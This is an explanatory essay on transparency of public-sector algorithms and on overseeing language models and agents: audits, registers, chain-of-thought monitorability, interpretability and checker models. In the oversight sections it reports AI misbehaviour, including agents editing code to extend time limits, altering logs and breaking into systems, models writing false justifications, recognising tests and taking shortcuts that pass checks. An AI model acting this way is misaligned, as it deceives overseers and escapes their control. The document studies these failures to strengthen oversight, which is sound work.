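The city could truthfully advertise 90 per cent accuracy for both groups, even though the model wrongly flags people in group B twice as often as people in group A and overlooks more than half the problems in group A. Under the test, the city would have to explain the difference. It might find that it holds more data on group B. Cofone and Strandburg describe this problem in child protection, where agencies know much more about poor families than about others and wrongly suspect them more often. If the city had no good explanation, it would have to disclose further details, such as the training data and the features. If gaming were a real danger, it could show the most sensitive details only to an auditor.

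### Testing the test

An application can look suspicious for innocent reasons. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 applications in one group and 300 of 1,000 in another. In both groups, 40 per cent of flagged applications and 2 per cent of the others have a problem, so a flag is equally strong evidence of a problem in either group. The model wrongly flags 60 of the 942 blameless applicants in the first group, or 6 per cent, and 180 of 866 in the second, or 21 per cent. These rates differ because problems are more common in the second group.

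Cofone and Strandburg cite COMPAS, the tool in the *Loomis* case, because it wrongly rated Black defendants as likely to reoffend more often than it made that mistake with white defendants. Its maker answered that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. Both statements can be true when the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ, so the test will raise a presumption against many systems whose makers did nothing selfish. It is still useful because an organisation should be able to explain such a gap, and the higher recorded rate in one group may come from closer policing. But the profile shows that something needs explaining, which is weaker than evidence of self-interest. Cofone and Strandburg also don't say how large a gap must be to raise the presumption, which a court would need to know.

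Deciding who should measure the errors is harder. Cofone and Strandburg would leave this to developers and organisations, because they hold the data, and require them to use the best available methods and publish them. But the parties under suspicion would then produce the evidence. If an organisation measured errors by comparing the model's results with its own investigators' past judgements, a prejudiced model could appear fair. It would be safer for an outsider to draw a random sample of files, with enough from each group to compare the groups, and judge each file afresh.

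The organisation may also lack the data it needs to compare groups, because privacy law restricts recording sensitive facts such as ethnicity. Monterie (2026) reports in *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* that the Dutch data protection authority will let the tax office use such data to check for discrimination, but only in exceptional cases.

Often nobody knows the true error rates, because nobody investigates the applications that the model clears. Cofone and Strandburg give three replies. An organisation that can't produce an error profile for an important decision has already failed a minimum standard. People can still compare outcomes, as in the table above, where the model flags 9 per cent of group A and 18 per cent of group B. A duty to publish would also push organisations to collect the missing data.

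The second reply is the weakest, because a gap in outcomes could come from either a biased model or a real difference between groups. The first could have drastic effects, since Cofone and Strandburg suggest that policymakers might ban a system whose user has no error profile. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that when the Dutch government's audit service examined algorithm management at eight national bodies, only two algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose. A ban would stop much of what these bodies do. It would be more workable to give an organisation a fixed period to investigate a random sample of cleared cases, and to withdraw its permission if it doesn't.

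### The SyRI judgment

A Dutch court held the state's secrecy against it in a case about SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), a system that linked personal data from different public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups and a trade union sued the state, which refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators because people might adjust their behaviour.

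On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and the state did not appeal. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But the state had not given the court enough information to check its description of how SyRI worked. People SyRI flagged weren't automatically told, so they could hardly defend themselves. The court saw a risk that the system discriminated against people with low incomes or a migration background, and could not establish whether the safeguards were adequate.

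The court held it against the state that no outsider could verify SyRI's predictions, though it did not find that they were poor or that the system had discriminated. This goes further than Cofone and Strandburg, who want a suspicious pattern before the burden shifts, although they too treat a missing error profile as a failure. The stricter approach makes sense for a system that searches the records of whole neighbourhoods, because an error profile for SyRI would have come from the same officials who refused to describe it. The judgment also leaves room for some secrecy. The state might have done better if an independent body had examined the model in confidence, but the legislation didn't provide for this.

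### Four audiences

Cofone and Strandburg consider public disclosure the ideal and would restrict only information that cheats or competitors could exploit. Other audiences should get more detail than the public, on terms that prevent them from passing it on.

| Audience | What it could receive | How the organisation limits the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, through a register | Purpose, types of data, error profile, impact assessments | Leaves out gameable details |
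| The affected person, through a notice | Her own record, what counted against her, where to object | Removes other people's data |
| An auditor or regulator | The model, its training data, internal tests | Binds the expert to confidentiality |
| A court | Whatever the dispute depends on | Shows it only to the judge, or to lawyers and experts under a court order |

The first two audiences need different documents, because an applicant can't find a mistake in her file by reading a register entry, and a journalist can't learn from a notice about that file whether the model flags migrants more often than others.

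The legal scholar Frank Pasquale introduced the idea of an expert who sees everything and keeps it confidential, which he called qualified transparency. Söderlund argues that the AI Act puts this into practice by giving oversight bodies broad powers to see information about AI systems. Courts apply the same idea when a judge examines secret material alone, as in national security cases. The Court of Justice chose a version of it in the case about CK's credit score.

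### What an auditor can find

An auditor's conclusions depend heavily on what the organisation lets her see. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues compared several levels of access. With query access, an auditor can only submit inputs and read the outputs. With what they call white-box access, she can examine the model's internal numbers and calculations and retrain it to see what changes. With their third type, outside-the-box access, she can see how the developers built the system, including their data, code, documentation and internal tests.

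| Access | What an auditor could learn about the benefits model |
|---|---|
| Queries | Changing only the applicant's nationality changes the score |
| Internal access | Which parts of the calculation produce the change, and which inputs are likely to make the model fail |
| Development documents | Past investigators' opinions served as the labels, and nobody tested for bias against parents |

Casper and colleagues conclude that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who can only query the system finds the failures she thinks to look for, and often can't tell what caused them. Internal access lets her search for failures far more efficiently, because she can calculate which change to an input would affect the output most. Development documents show her where to look.

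How much an auditor gains from internal access depends on the model. Amsterdam's model added up a separate contribution from each feature, so an auditor who could see exact scores could reconstruct most of the calculation just by querying it and changing one feature at a time. She couldn't do this with a large neural network, where the effect of one input depends on all the others. For the simpler model, the documents would be more useful to her than the internals, because no number of queries would reveal that the labels came from officials' opinions.

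Companies worry that giving auditors internal access to their models will lead to leaks. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work on the company's premises or through a restricted connection, under contracts that make them liable for leaks. These arrangements cost money, but they weaken the case for limiting auditors to queries.

### What access inspectors have in 2026

On paper, public authorities in the EU will have more access than any private auditor. Article 74 of the AI Act gives them full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data used to train and test it. They can also demand the source code if they need it to assess whether the system complies and their other checks are not enough. But the requirements they would be checking don't apply until December 2027. According to Monterie (2026), in *AP waarschuwt*, the same date applies to the assessment that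 certain organisations must carry out before they use a high-risk system. Another limit, according to Söderlund, is that the Act relies mostly on providers to assess their own high-risk systems. If no authority inspects a system, its provider may be the only one to examine it.

National governments also have to give authorities these powers. The Dutch government opened a public consultation on its bill in April 2026, closing on 1 June according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet stap met toezicht op Europese AI-regels* (2026). The bill would make the data protection authority responsible for AI in areas with no obvious supervisor. The authority has warned that nothing can currently be done about unsafe and discriminatory algorithms, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Kabinet moet haast maken met regels voor AI, zegt waakhond AP*.

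That overstates the authority's weakness, since it used data protection law to fine Uber in August. It also used its existing powers to inspect the Dutch tax office. Metro's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026) reports that the office failed on 10 of 12 points. It could not show that its algorithm-assisted decisions involved meaningful human intervention, did too little to prevent discrimination by automated selection criteria, and often didn't record which employees had looked at whose data. An inspector can find all this in an organisation's records and procedures, without examining the models. The office expects fixing everything to take several more years.

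Private auditors mostly see what the organisation agrees to show them. Lighthouse Reports, for example, depended on Amsterdam's willingness to cooperate.

### How full the registers are

A public register works only if organisations fill it in. Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies are meant to publish a short plain-language description of each tool, followed by technical details. Central government departments have had to use it since February 2024. In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained that there were only 33 records as of that January.

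The Dutch register is much larger. Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, and 513 organisations had joined by then. The register had 675 descriptions at the start of 2025, according to a government letter on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the state's official publications site. Amsterdam had published 69, Utrecht 45 and The Hague 43, but many municipalities, including some that had joined, had published none.

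Nobody knows how many algorithms the Dutch government uses, so the register's total can't show how many are missing. Partial counts suggest that the gaps were large. The Netherlands Court of Audit once found only 5 per cent of 433 government AI systems in the register, according to Tweakers' *Rekenkamer*, though the 433 include experiments and systems no longer in use. The tax office identified 84 algorithms in one category for registration. It had published 35 entries after dealing with 39 of them, some of which it grouped together, according to another letter on Officiële Bekendmakingen.

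That letter also promised that the benefits agency would register its algorithms in 2026. On 5 December 2026, Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported that the agency was still using an unregistered algorithm to find parents who might have to repay a lot of childcare benefit. To help these parents, the agency offers them a personal adviser, and more than 1,800 had accepted by June 2024. But the Court of Audit found in 2025 that staff who investigate abuse could read the advisers' notes. A parent would want to know that before talking openly to an adviser, and without a register entry she has little chance of finding out.

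Registration is largely voluntary, so the register lists only some algorithms. Security.NL's *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wil verplicht algoritmeregister voor publieke sector* reports that the data protection authority wants to make registration compulsory. Organisations also choose which category to register their algorithms under. In June, only 41 entries were for high-risk AI systems, 653 were for "impactful" algorithms and 757 were for others. The authority suspects that some bodies register AI systems as ordinary algorithms, for which the rules are less strict.

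Even published entries often leave out the facts that matter most. The audit service checked 37 entries from ten national bodies, and Gemeente.nu summarises the results. Administrative fields were nearly always complete, but the impact assessment field was empty in two-thirds of entries, and a third of the entries were unclear to outsiders. Organisations listed almost only advantages under "considerations". Five of the ten bodies had no process for registering algorithms they had bought. It also isn't always clear whether an algorithm's developer or its user should register it.

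Amsterdam's Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check is better than most. It names three impact assessments, links to one of them, and explains step by step what staff do with a flag. But it too lists only advantages and gives no error rates. It states that there is meaningful human intervention but gives no figure for how often staff overruled the model. Making the register compulsory with the same fields would add entries but not make it much more useful. If organisations had to add an error profile, readers could check some of the advantages they claim.

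### Relying on someone else's verdict

When access is confidential, most people will never see the evidence and must decide whether to believe an expert who has examined the system and found it acceptable. Cofone and Strandburg concede that intermediaries can have the same problem as the organisations they check. An auditor wants to be hired again, and an agency may go easy on another part of government. They suggest paying attention to how auditors are funded, and perhaps giving bodies that represent affected groups a legal duty of loyalty to those groups.

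Deloitte and two data protection bodies approved the Smart Check project, but the pilot then failed to show that the model was fair. The reviewers weren't necessarily careless, because they couldn't know before the pilot how it would go. But residents would have been wrong to take the approvals as proof of fairness.

People can reasonably rely on an auditor who can find serious faults and is willing to report them. Suppose 20 per cent of systems have a serious fault. One auditor approves all the sound systems and 95 per cent of the faulty ones. Of the systems she approves, 19 per cent are faulty, so her approval is almost no evidence that a system is sound. Another auditor approves 90 per cent of the sound systems and 20 per cent of the faulty ones, so only about 5 per cent of the systems she approves are faulty. People can't calculate this for a real auditor, but they can ask whether she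 has ever rejected anything. The Dutch data protection authority is more credible in this respect because it failed the tax office on 10 points out of 12.

People also need to know who chose and paid the auditor, what question she answered, which version of the system she tested and what access she had. An audit of data security does not test for discrimination, and an approval based only on querying the system deserves less trust than one based on the model and its documents. None of these facts is a trade secret or helps anyone cheat, so organisations should publish them with every audit result.

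Even a good audit covers only the system, not each person's file. The benefit applicant may reasonably accept an auditor's view that the model treats single parents fairly, because she can't test that herself, but she shouldn't have to take anyone's word that her own file is correct, since she is usually the person best able to check it.

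## Overseeing language models and agents

Smart Check used 15 facts about each application to produce one score. Suppose the city instead has a language model read the whole file and draft the decision letter. The file may contain emails, bank statements and a caseworker's notes, so an auditor has no fixed list of inputs to vary one at a time.

A language model's output is also much longer than a score. If a letter makes 30 factual statements and each has an independent 98 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 per cent. The reviewer has to find any wrong statements instead of accepting or overruling the letter as a whole, and the earlier condition for when review improves accuracy applies to each statement separately.

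An agent is a language model that can also act through other software. The city might ask one to check whether an applicant meets a residence rule. The agent makes a plan, searches databases, opens documents and may write to the applicant. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, point out that people who use agents delegate discretion as well as actions. They cite a system for automating research that the company Sakana AI tested in 2024. The system should have made its experiments faster when they exceeded their time limit, but it tried to edit the code to extend the limit. Someone who saw only the results would not have known that it had tried this.

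### What an overseer can look at

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to its *Technical primer* (2026), people can use the system's actions, outputs and any other available evidence to judge this. In practice, there are five main kinds of evidence.

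| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | Errors that someone can check against the facts | A bad method that happened to give a good result |
| Sources | Whether the cited documents support the answer | Documents the model ignored |
| Log of actions | Which files the agent opened and what it changed | Why it did so |
| Written reasoning | What the model wrote down on the way to its answer | Whatever influenced the answer without appearing in the text |
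| Readings of internal activity | Influences that the model didn't write down | Whatever the reading tool gets wrong |

Five sources that repeat a claim may all derive from the same one. *We can't control AI if we can't control where it gets its information from*, a TechRadar article by a company founder, describes how a claim can pass from a research paper to a news story, a blog and a forum, until nobody can easily trace it back to the original evidence.

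A complete log can be too long to use. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to name the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer would need half an hour to read it, which is probably longer than looking up the answer would take.

An overseer also needs to know that the agent couldn't change the log. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that investigators from the evaluator METR found small alterations by the agents in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, and couldn't rule out having missed others that were harder to detect. An organisation should therefore keep its logs where the agent has no permission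 to write.

The reviewer in a city office may not get the model's written reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI companies offered their customers in May 2026, OpenAI provided summaries of its models' reasoning but not the original text. Anthropic could provide the full text, a summary written by a model, or nothing, which was the default for its Fable and Mythos models. A reviewer who gets only a summary can't tell what it leaves out.

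### What went wrong in a laboratory

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex carry out ordinary research tasks. They conclude that effective oversight has four components:

- *Knowledge* is a realistic understanding of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- *Observation* means being able to see and interpret its intermediate steps as well as its output.
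- *Control* covers limits on the agent's tools, data and permitted actions.
- *Intervention* is stepping in to stop, redirect or correct the agent in time.

The first two roughly correspond to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and the last two to causal power. Passi and Singh focus less on the overseer's motives and more on timing. In the systems they studied, builders put most effort into intervention, partly because a confirmation button is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done, although the button is little use to an overseer who can't tell when to press it.

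People can oversee an agent's work after it is done, while it is under way or before it starts. Passi and Singh call these practices post-hoc auditing, real-time monitoring and steering, respectively. The laboratory had trouble with all three.

An audit found that an agent had reached an acceptable answer by the wrong method. The agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging the data for each fly and then across the group. Instead, it used only one fly. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed the test. The audit team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed the agent's steps. A benefits agent could similarly recommend the right decision after reading only one of six bank statements, and then recommend the wrong one for the next applicant.

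To monitor the agents, the lead researcher, Ryo, used a simple graph of the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. The legs of a walking fly alternate, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in turn, something has gone wrong. Passi and Singh recommend this kind of selective display over a scrolling log of everything the agent does. But Ryo also described an error that the graph wouldn't reveal. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between the two programming languages can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the graph still looks plausible. A selective display mostly catches errors that its designer anticipated. The case is also limited evidence about live monitoring, because the team examined the agents' work after each run rather than watching them continuously.

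To steer the agent, the team had to decide how much to tell it in advance. With a minimal prompt, the agent had to choose most of the method itself and did slightly worse. A maximal prompt spelled out intermediate steps and supplied helper code, but it cost more to run in one small experiment, and the team's supervisor worried that it would "smuggle a solution" into the test. An office that isn't testing its agents can ignore the supervisor's concern, but it still has to pay someone to write out the method, which uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

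Passi and Singh's fieldwork shows how such failures happen, but it gives no failure rates and covers research tasks rather than decisions about people. Their recommendations would still apply to a welfare office. They recommend that builders let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it. Organisations that use agents should secure access to logs in their contracts and decide in advance who may stop an agent, withdraw its access or order a rerun. The people who do this need working time set aside for it.

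### Faithful and unfaithful reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is faithful if it reports the considerations that determined the answer. It can be sensible without being faithful. For example, a model might draft a refusal because an applicant's name sounds foreign, but write in its reasoning that she hasn't proved her address. A reviewer who trusts the reasoning will check the address and miss the discrimination.

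Passi and Singh describe chain of thought as an explanation that a model produces after the task, and consider it a poor substitute for a proper record. That criticism applies less to reasoning the model writes before it answers, because the model may need that text to work out its answer.

To measure faithfulness, researchers can add a hint to a question and look at the cases where it changes the answer:

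faithfulness score = cases where the reasoning mentions the hint / cases where the hint changed the answer

Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian press report, summarises an experiment Anthropic published in April 2025 on whether models disclose the hints they use to answer questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed them 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often left out the hint and wrote false justifications.

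Both models are now old, and in July 2026 Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava challenged the measure by showing that a hint can influence the written steps even if the text never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. At that rate, a model that scored 25 per cent would have a corrected score above 62 per cent. This is a fair objection to the hint test as a measure of faithfulness, but the original score still matters to an overseer, because she can hardly recognise the influence of a hint that the text doesn't mention.

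In a replication, Dhoot found that eleven models readily followed simple hints but wrote out their reasoning when using the hint required real computation. Written reasoning should therefore reveal most on problems that a model can't solve without it.

### Why written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence

Drawing on AISI's tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

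OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, measures monitorability indirectly, by testing how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning and how well it can change its written reasoning when told to. A model that scores high on the first test may leave no reasoning to read, and one that scores high on the second may write reasoning that isn't reliable.

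Ability to reason without writing improved with some changes to the models' architecture and with lower perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word, or part of a word, that actually came next. If the model gave each one a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Developers try to lower perplexity because this makes models more capable in general, so they can't easily avoid the loss of monitorability that comes with it. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and urges all leading developers to publish their figures, as OpenAI has done.

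Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. This control has grown quickly. In March 2026 OpenAI found that models had surprisingly little control over their reasoning and called this good news for monitoring. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9 per cent of cases in one test, compared with 16.1 and 1.7 per cent for two earlier models.

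Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, and a model that can alter its reasoning on instruction won't necessarily do so unprompted. OpenAI also reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. This is reassuring only if the monitor would have caught misbehaviour equally well in both models, since fewer flags could also mean that Astra's misbehaviour was harder to detect.

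The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the output. The quantity it increases is mutual information:

*I*(reasoning; output) = *H*(output) − *H*(output | reasoning)

*H* stands for uncertainty, so the formula measures how much reading the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. The training improved monitorability in all three models that the researchers had first made harder to monitor, and also in models they hadn't altered in this way. But reasoning that predicts an output doesn't have to give its real cause. For example, "She hasn't proved her address" predicts a refusal very well, even if the applicant's name caused it.

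### Turning internal activity into text

A language model calculates with long lists of numbers called activations, which people can't read directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for translating them using two copies of the language model. The first copy turns an activation into a description in ordinary language, and the second predicts the original numbers from that description alone. The two copies are trained to make the prediction closely match the original, which is possible only if the description carries information about the activation.

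Anthropic used the method in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating a situation as a test, although it never wrote this down. The researchers confirmed the case studies with other methods. Such cases matter to overseers because a model that behaves well only in tests could pass all of them.

However, the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful. A description could contain a false detail that does not affect the reconstruction, and a reader would have no way to tell it from the true ones.

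*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why Anthropic is putting more work into monitoring what happens inside its models. The company expects outputs and written reasoning to reveal less as models do more of their thinking internally, and its Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect activations directly. But as long as descriptions of activations can contain false details that nobody can spot, they are more useful for deciding where to investigate than for clearing a model of suspicion.

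A city that uses a model over the internet can't access the model's activations, so it depends on the provider, or on an auditor with internal access, to take these readings and report the results.

### One AI checking another

No office can read every log, so organisations increasingly give that work to another model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says it is typical to have one advanced AI agent review another's actions and reasoning.

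A checking model can greatly reduce how much people have to read. Suppose a model drafts 10,000 letters, of which 200 contain a serious error. A checking model flags 81 per cent of the bad letters and 5 per cent of the good ones. Caseworkers then read 652 letters instead of 10,000, including 162 of the 200 with serious errors. They have to trust that the other 9,348 letters are fine, although 38 of them contain serious errors.

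Giving a checker more evidence doesn't always make it better. In a British security simulation reported by Exame, one OpenAI model checked another and caught 81 per cent of violations when it was given only the log of actions, but 49 per cent when it was also given the full written reasoning. The reasoning may have made the violations look justified. OpenAI published neither the number of cases nor an explanation, so it isn't clear how far the result generalises. *Monitoring Monitorability* found the opposite in other tests, where monitors given the reasoning did better than those given only actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. An organisation therefore has to test whether its own checker does better with the reasoning or without it.

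Measuring the miss rate takes a larger sample than a city might expect. If the checker in the example missed 51 per cent of the bad letters, 102 errors would get through instead of 38. A random sample of 300 unflagged letters would contain about three errors at the higher miss rate and about one at the lower, a difference that chance could easily produce. The city could measure the miss rate more efficiently by planting known errors among the drafts.

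A second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two checkers each miss 19 per cent of errors, together they will miss less than 4 per cent if their mistakes are independent, but still 19 per cent if they miss the same errors. Models from the same family are more likely to make the same mistakes, so a city should be wary of a supplier that checks its model with a closely related one.

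AI can also explain a system to people who have to judge it. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that it could translate technical records for courts, legislators and the public, and point out the assumptions a decision depends on. In his example, changing one number in a US air quality standard took three years, and officials had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page preamble. Few people outside the agency could read all that material, but many could ask questions of a model that had read it.

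If every statement in a model's answer links to a passage in the record, a judge can check what the answer includes, but she can't check what it leaves out without searching the record herself. Unless she does, she has to trust the model's selection. She could ask a second model to argue the other side, which might reveal some omissions, but both models could overlook the same document.

Caputo would supplement such tools with a dossier on each AI system an agency uses, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory, 445 of them high-impact, so courts would probably need AI to read the dossiers too.

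### Putting claims of supervision in writing

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) calls for organisations to document how they supervise each system and which risks that supervision addresses. It distinguishes control, which operates before or during use and aims to prevent failures, from oversight, which works through policy or after-the-fact review. Oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to some form of control. For example, a manager who learns from a log that an agent sent 50 wrong letters also needs a way to stop it from sending more.

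Their template has seven fields. The city could fill it in like this for the model that drafts letters:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Method | A caseworker reads every draft |
| Timing and type | During use; human control |
| Risks addressed | False statements about the applicant |
| Human involvement | The caseworker approves, edits or rejects the draft |
| Conditions for it to work | Ten minutes per letter and access to the full file |
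| How it can fail | The caseworker skims; the draft ignores a document |
| Review plan | Planted errors every week, with results to a manager |

Manheim and Homewood say an organisation has to argue that its method of supervision is sufficient for the risk, in documents that are public or that outsiders have reviewed. Stating that there is a human in the loop doesn't prove this. Without such documents, nobody can distinguish the organisation's claims from "safety-washing", or supervision for show. They rank organisations on five levels. At the lowest, teams haven't defined the risks and publish nothing about their controls. At the highest, teams document their measures publicly before using the system even internally, keep monitoring it, and prepare for risks they haven't identified.

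One suggestion for organisations with no better measure is to multiply the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If a city's caseworkers read 90 per cent of letters to applicants, notice 60 per cent of the errors in them and correct 80 per cent of those before posting, they correct 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 43 per cent, of all errors. More than half of the errors still reach applicants, although the city can truthfully say that people check nearly all its letters.

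A city could fill in all seven fields with plausible text and supervise no better than before, the usual weakness of a checklist. But the template commits the city to claims that others can test. If an inspector finds that caseworkers have three minutes per letter, the inspector can use the city's own document to show that its method doesn't work. Manheim and Homewood also accept that sometimes no method will be adequate. For example, they doubt that anyone can meaningfully supervise a model's changes to complex software in real time, because even the software's developers often don't understand what a change will do.

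A city can document its caseworkers, but only the developer can supply figures on how far the model's reasoning can be trusted. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) asks developers to give third parties access to the reasoning and publish four indicators: whether it is in natural language, whether it is faithful, how often monitors detect problems, and how much detection improves when monitors read the reasoning. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none covered all four. The last indicator would be especially useful to a city choosing what to show its checking model, because the reasoning helped in some tests but more than doubled the missed violations in another.

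## What must be recorded to measure deskilling

A caseworker who only checks a model's draft letters no longer gets the writing practice that taught her to recognize a wrong one. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same problem in process plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate what they can and leave people to deal with the rest, including the automation's failures. Handling a failure takes more skill than normal running, but operators who mostly watch lose the practice that gave them that skill. Bainbridge reported a concern that the operators of her day were relying on what they had learned by running plants by hand, experience that later generations wouldn't have. She suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in.

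Whether human oversight still works depends partly on unaided performance, meaning how well people do the task with the AI switched off. Deskilling is a fall in unaided performance caused by working with AI. An organisation's ordinary results don't reveal this fall, because people and the AI produce those results together.

### Output and ability

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, uses separate symbols for the quantities that people tend to confuse:

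- *Y* is the immediate output, produced with the AI.
- *K*₀ is a person's unaided capability before a period of using the AI, and *K*₁ is her unaided capability afterwards. Both include retaining a skill over time and applying it to new problems.
- *Z* is the condition the organisation assigns, such as whether the AI supplies an answer, a hint or feedback on the person's own attempt.
- *A* is the share of the thinking that the person actually does, including planning, checking and correcting.

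The change in capability is *K*₁ − *K*₀. The organisation controls *Z*, but *Z* doesn't determine *A*. Someone who gets only hints may click through them without thinking, and someone who gets a full answer may still work the case out to check it. Drawing on an experiment, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) likewise treats deskilling as depending on how people use AI, not just on whether they have it.

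Suppose a city tests its caseworkers when it introduces a model and again a year later, after the supplier has improved the model.

| | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 85% right | 95% right |
| Caseworkers with the AI (*Y*) | 89% right | 95% right |
| Caseworkers without the AI (*K*₀, then *K*₁) | 80% right | 70% right |
| AI outputs overruled | 11% | 2% |

Over the year, the caseworkers went from overruling half of the AI's errors to a fifth, and from 4 per cent of its correct outputs to 1 per cent. A manager who sees only the usage log and the final results has no reason to worry, since accuracy has risen by 6 points and people should overrule a better model less often. Even the drop in errors caught wouldn't prove deskilling, because the improved model's mistakes may be harder to spot. To tell whether the caseworkers have lost skill, the city also needs the data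 in the third row.

Fan makes the same point about the largest datasets on AI use, which cover millions of conversations but record neither *K*₀ nor *K*₁. They include labels for how people use the AI, but such labels need checking. When Fan classified job tasks by the kind of thinking they require, using only the first verb of each description, the results agreed only moderately with human judgement (κ = 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two people who read the full descriptions agreed much more closely with each other (κ = 0.80).

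Results from work done with AI can't replace a test of how people perform without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who did better with AI tended to do worse without it. Workers' own assessments can't replace the test either, since participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) were often highly confident while missing hidden defects in an AI agent's work.

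### What to record about each case

| Record | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Whether the AI was on | Counting assisted work as unaided |
| Which version was running | Attributing a change in the model to the person |
| What it displayed | Treating a hint and a full answer as the same help |
| The person's judgement before seeing the output | Mistaking deference to the AI for independent agreement |
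| Later edits and the final decision | Overlooking right answers that she changed to wrong ones |
| How difficult the case was | Mistaking harder work for lower skill |
| The true outcome | Counting agreement with the AI as accuracy |
| Time spent before and after the output appeared | Mistaking haste for lost skill |

Case difficulty is easily neglected, but without a record of it, a change in the mix of cases can look like deskilling. Suppose a caseworker working unaided gets 90 per cent of easy cases and 60 per cent of hard ones right. If 70 per cent of her cases are easy, she scores 81 per cent overall. If the AI then takes over most of the easy ones, so that only 30 per cent of her cases are easy, she scores 69 per cent without having lost any skill. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, warns that if the doctors with the most AI support later do worse,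 the support isn't necessarily to blame, because doctors probably get more support on harder cases. Greengrass would compare each doctor with her own earlier unaided results on that type of case and adjust for difficulty.

Recording a person's judgement before they see the AI's output is especially useful because it shows how they perform almost unaided on every case. In Greengrass's example, an emergency doctor writes down the possible diagnoses, the findings that would distinguish them and her confidence before the system shows its own list. This is not fully unaided work, because people may try less hard when they know the AI's answer is available. Having to record a judgement first may also help the doctor keep up her skill, so an organisation that requires it learns less about what happens to skill without the requirement.

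Timing gives a rough measure of *A*. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) recorded the share of time people spent on a logic puzzle before asking for AI help. This share was a better indicator of who improved than the number of requests.

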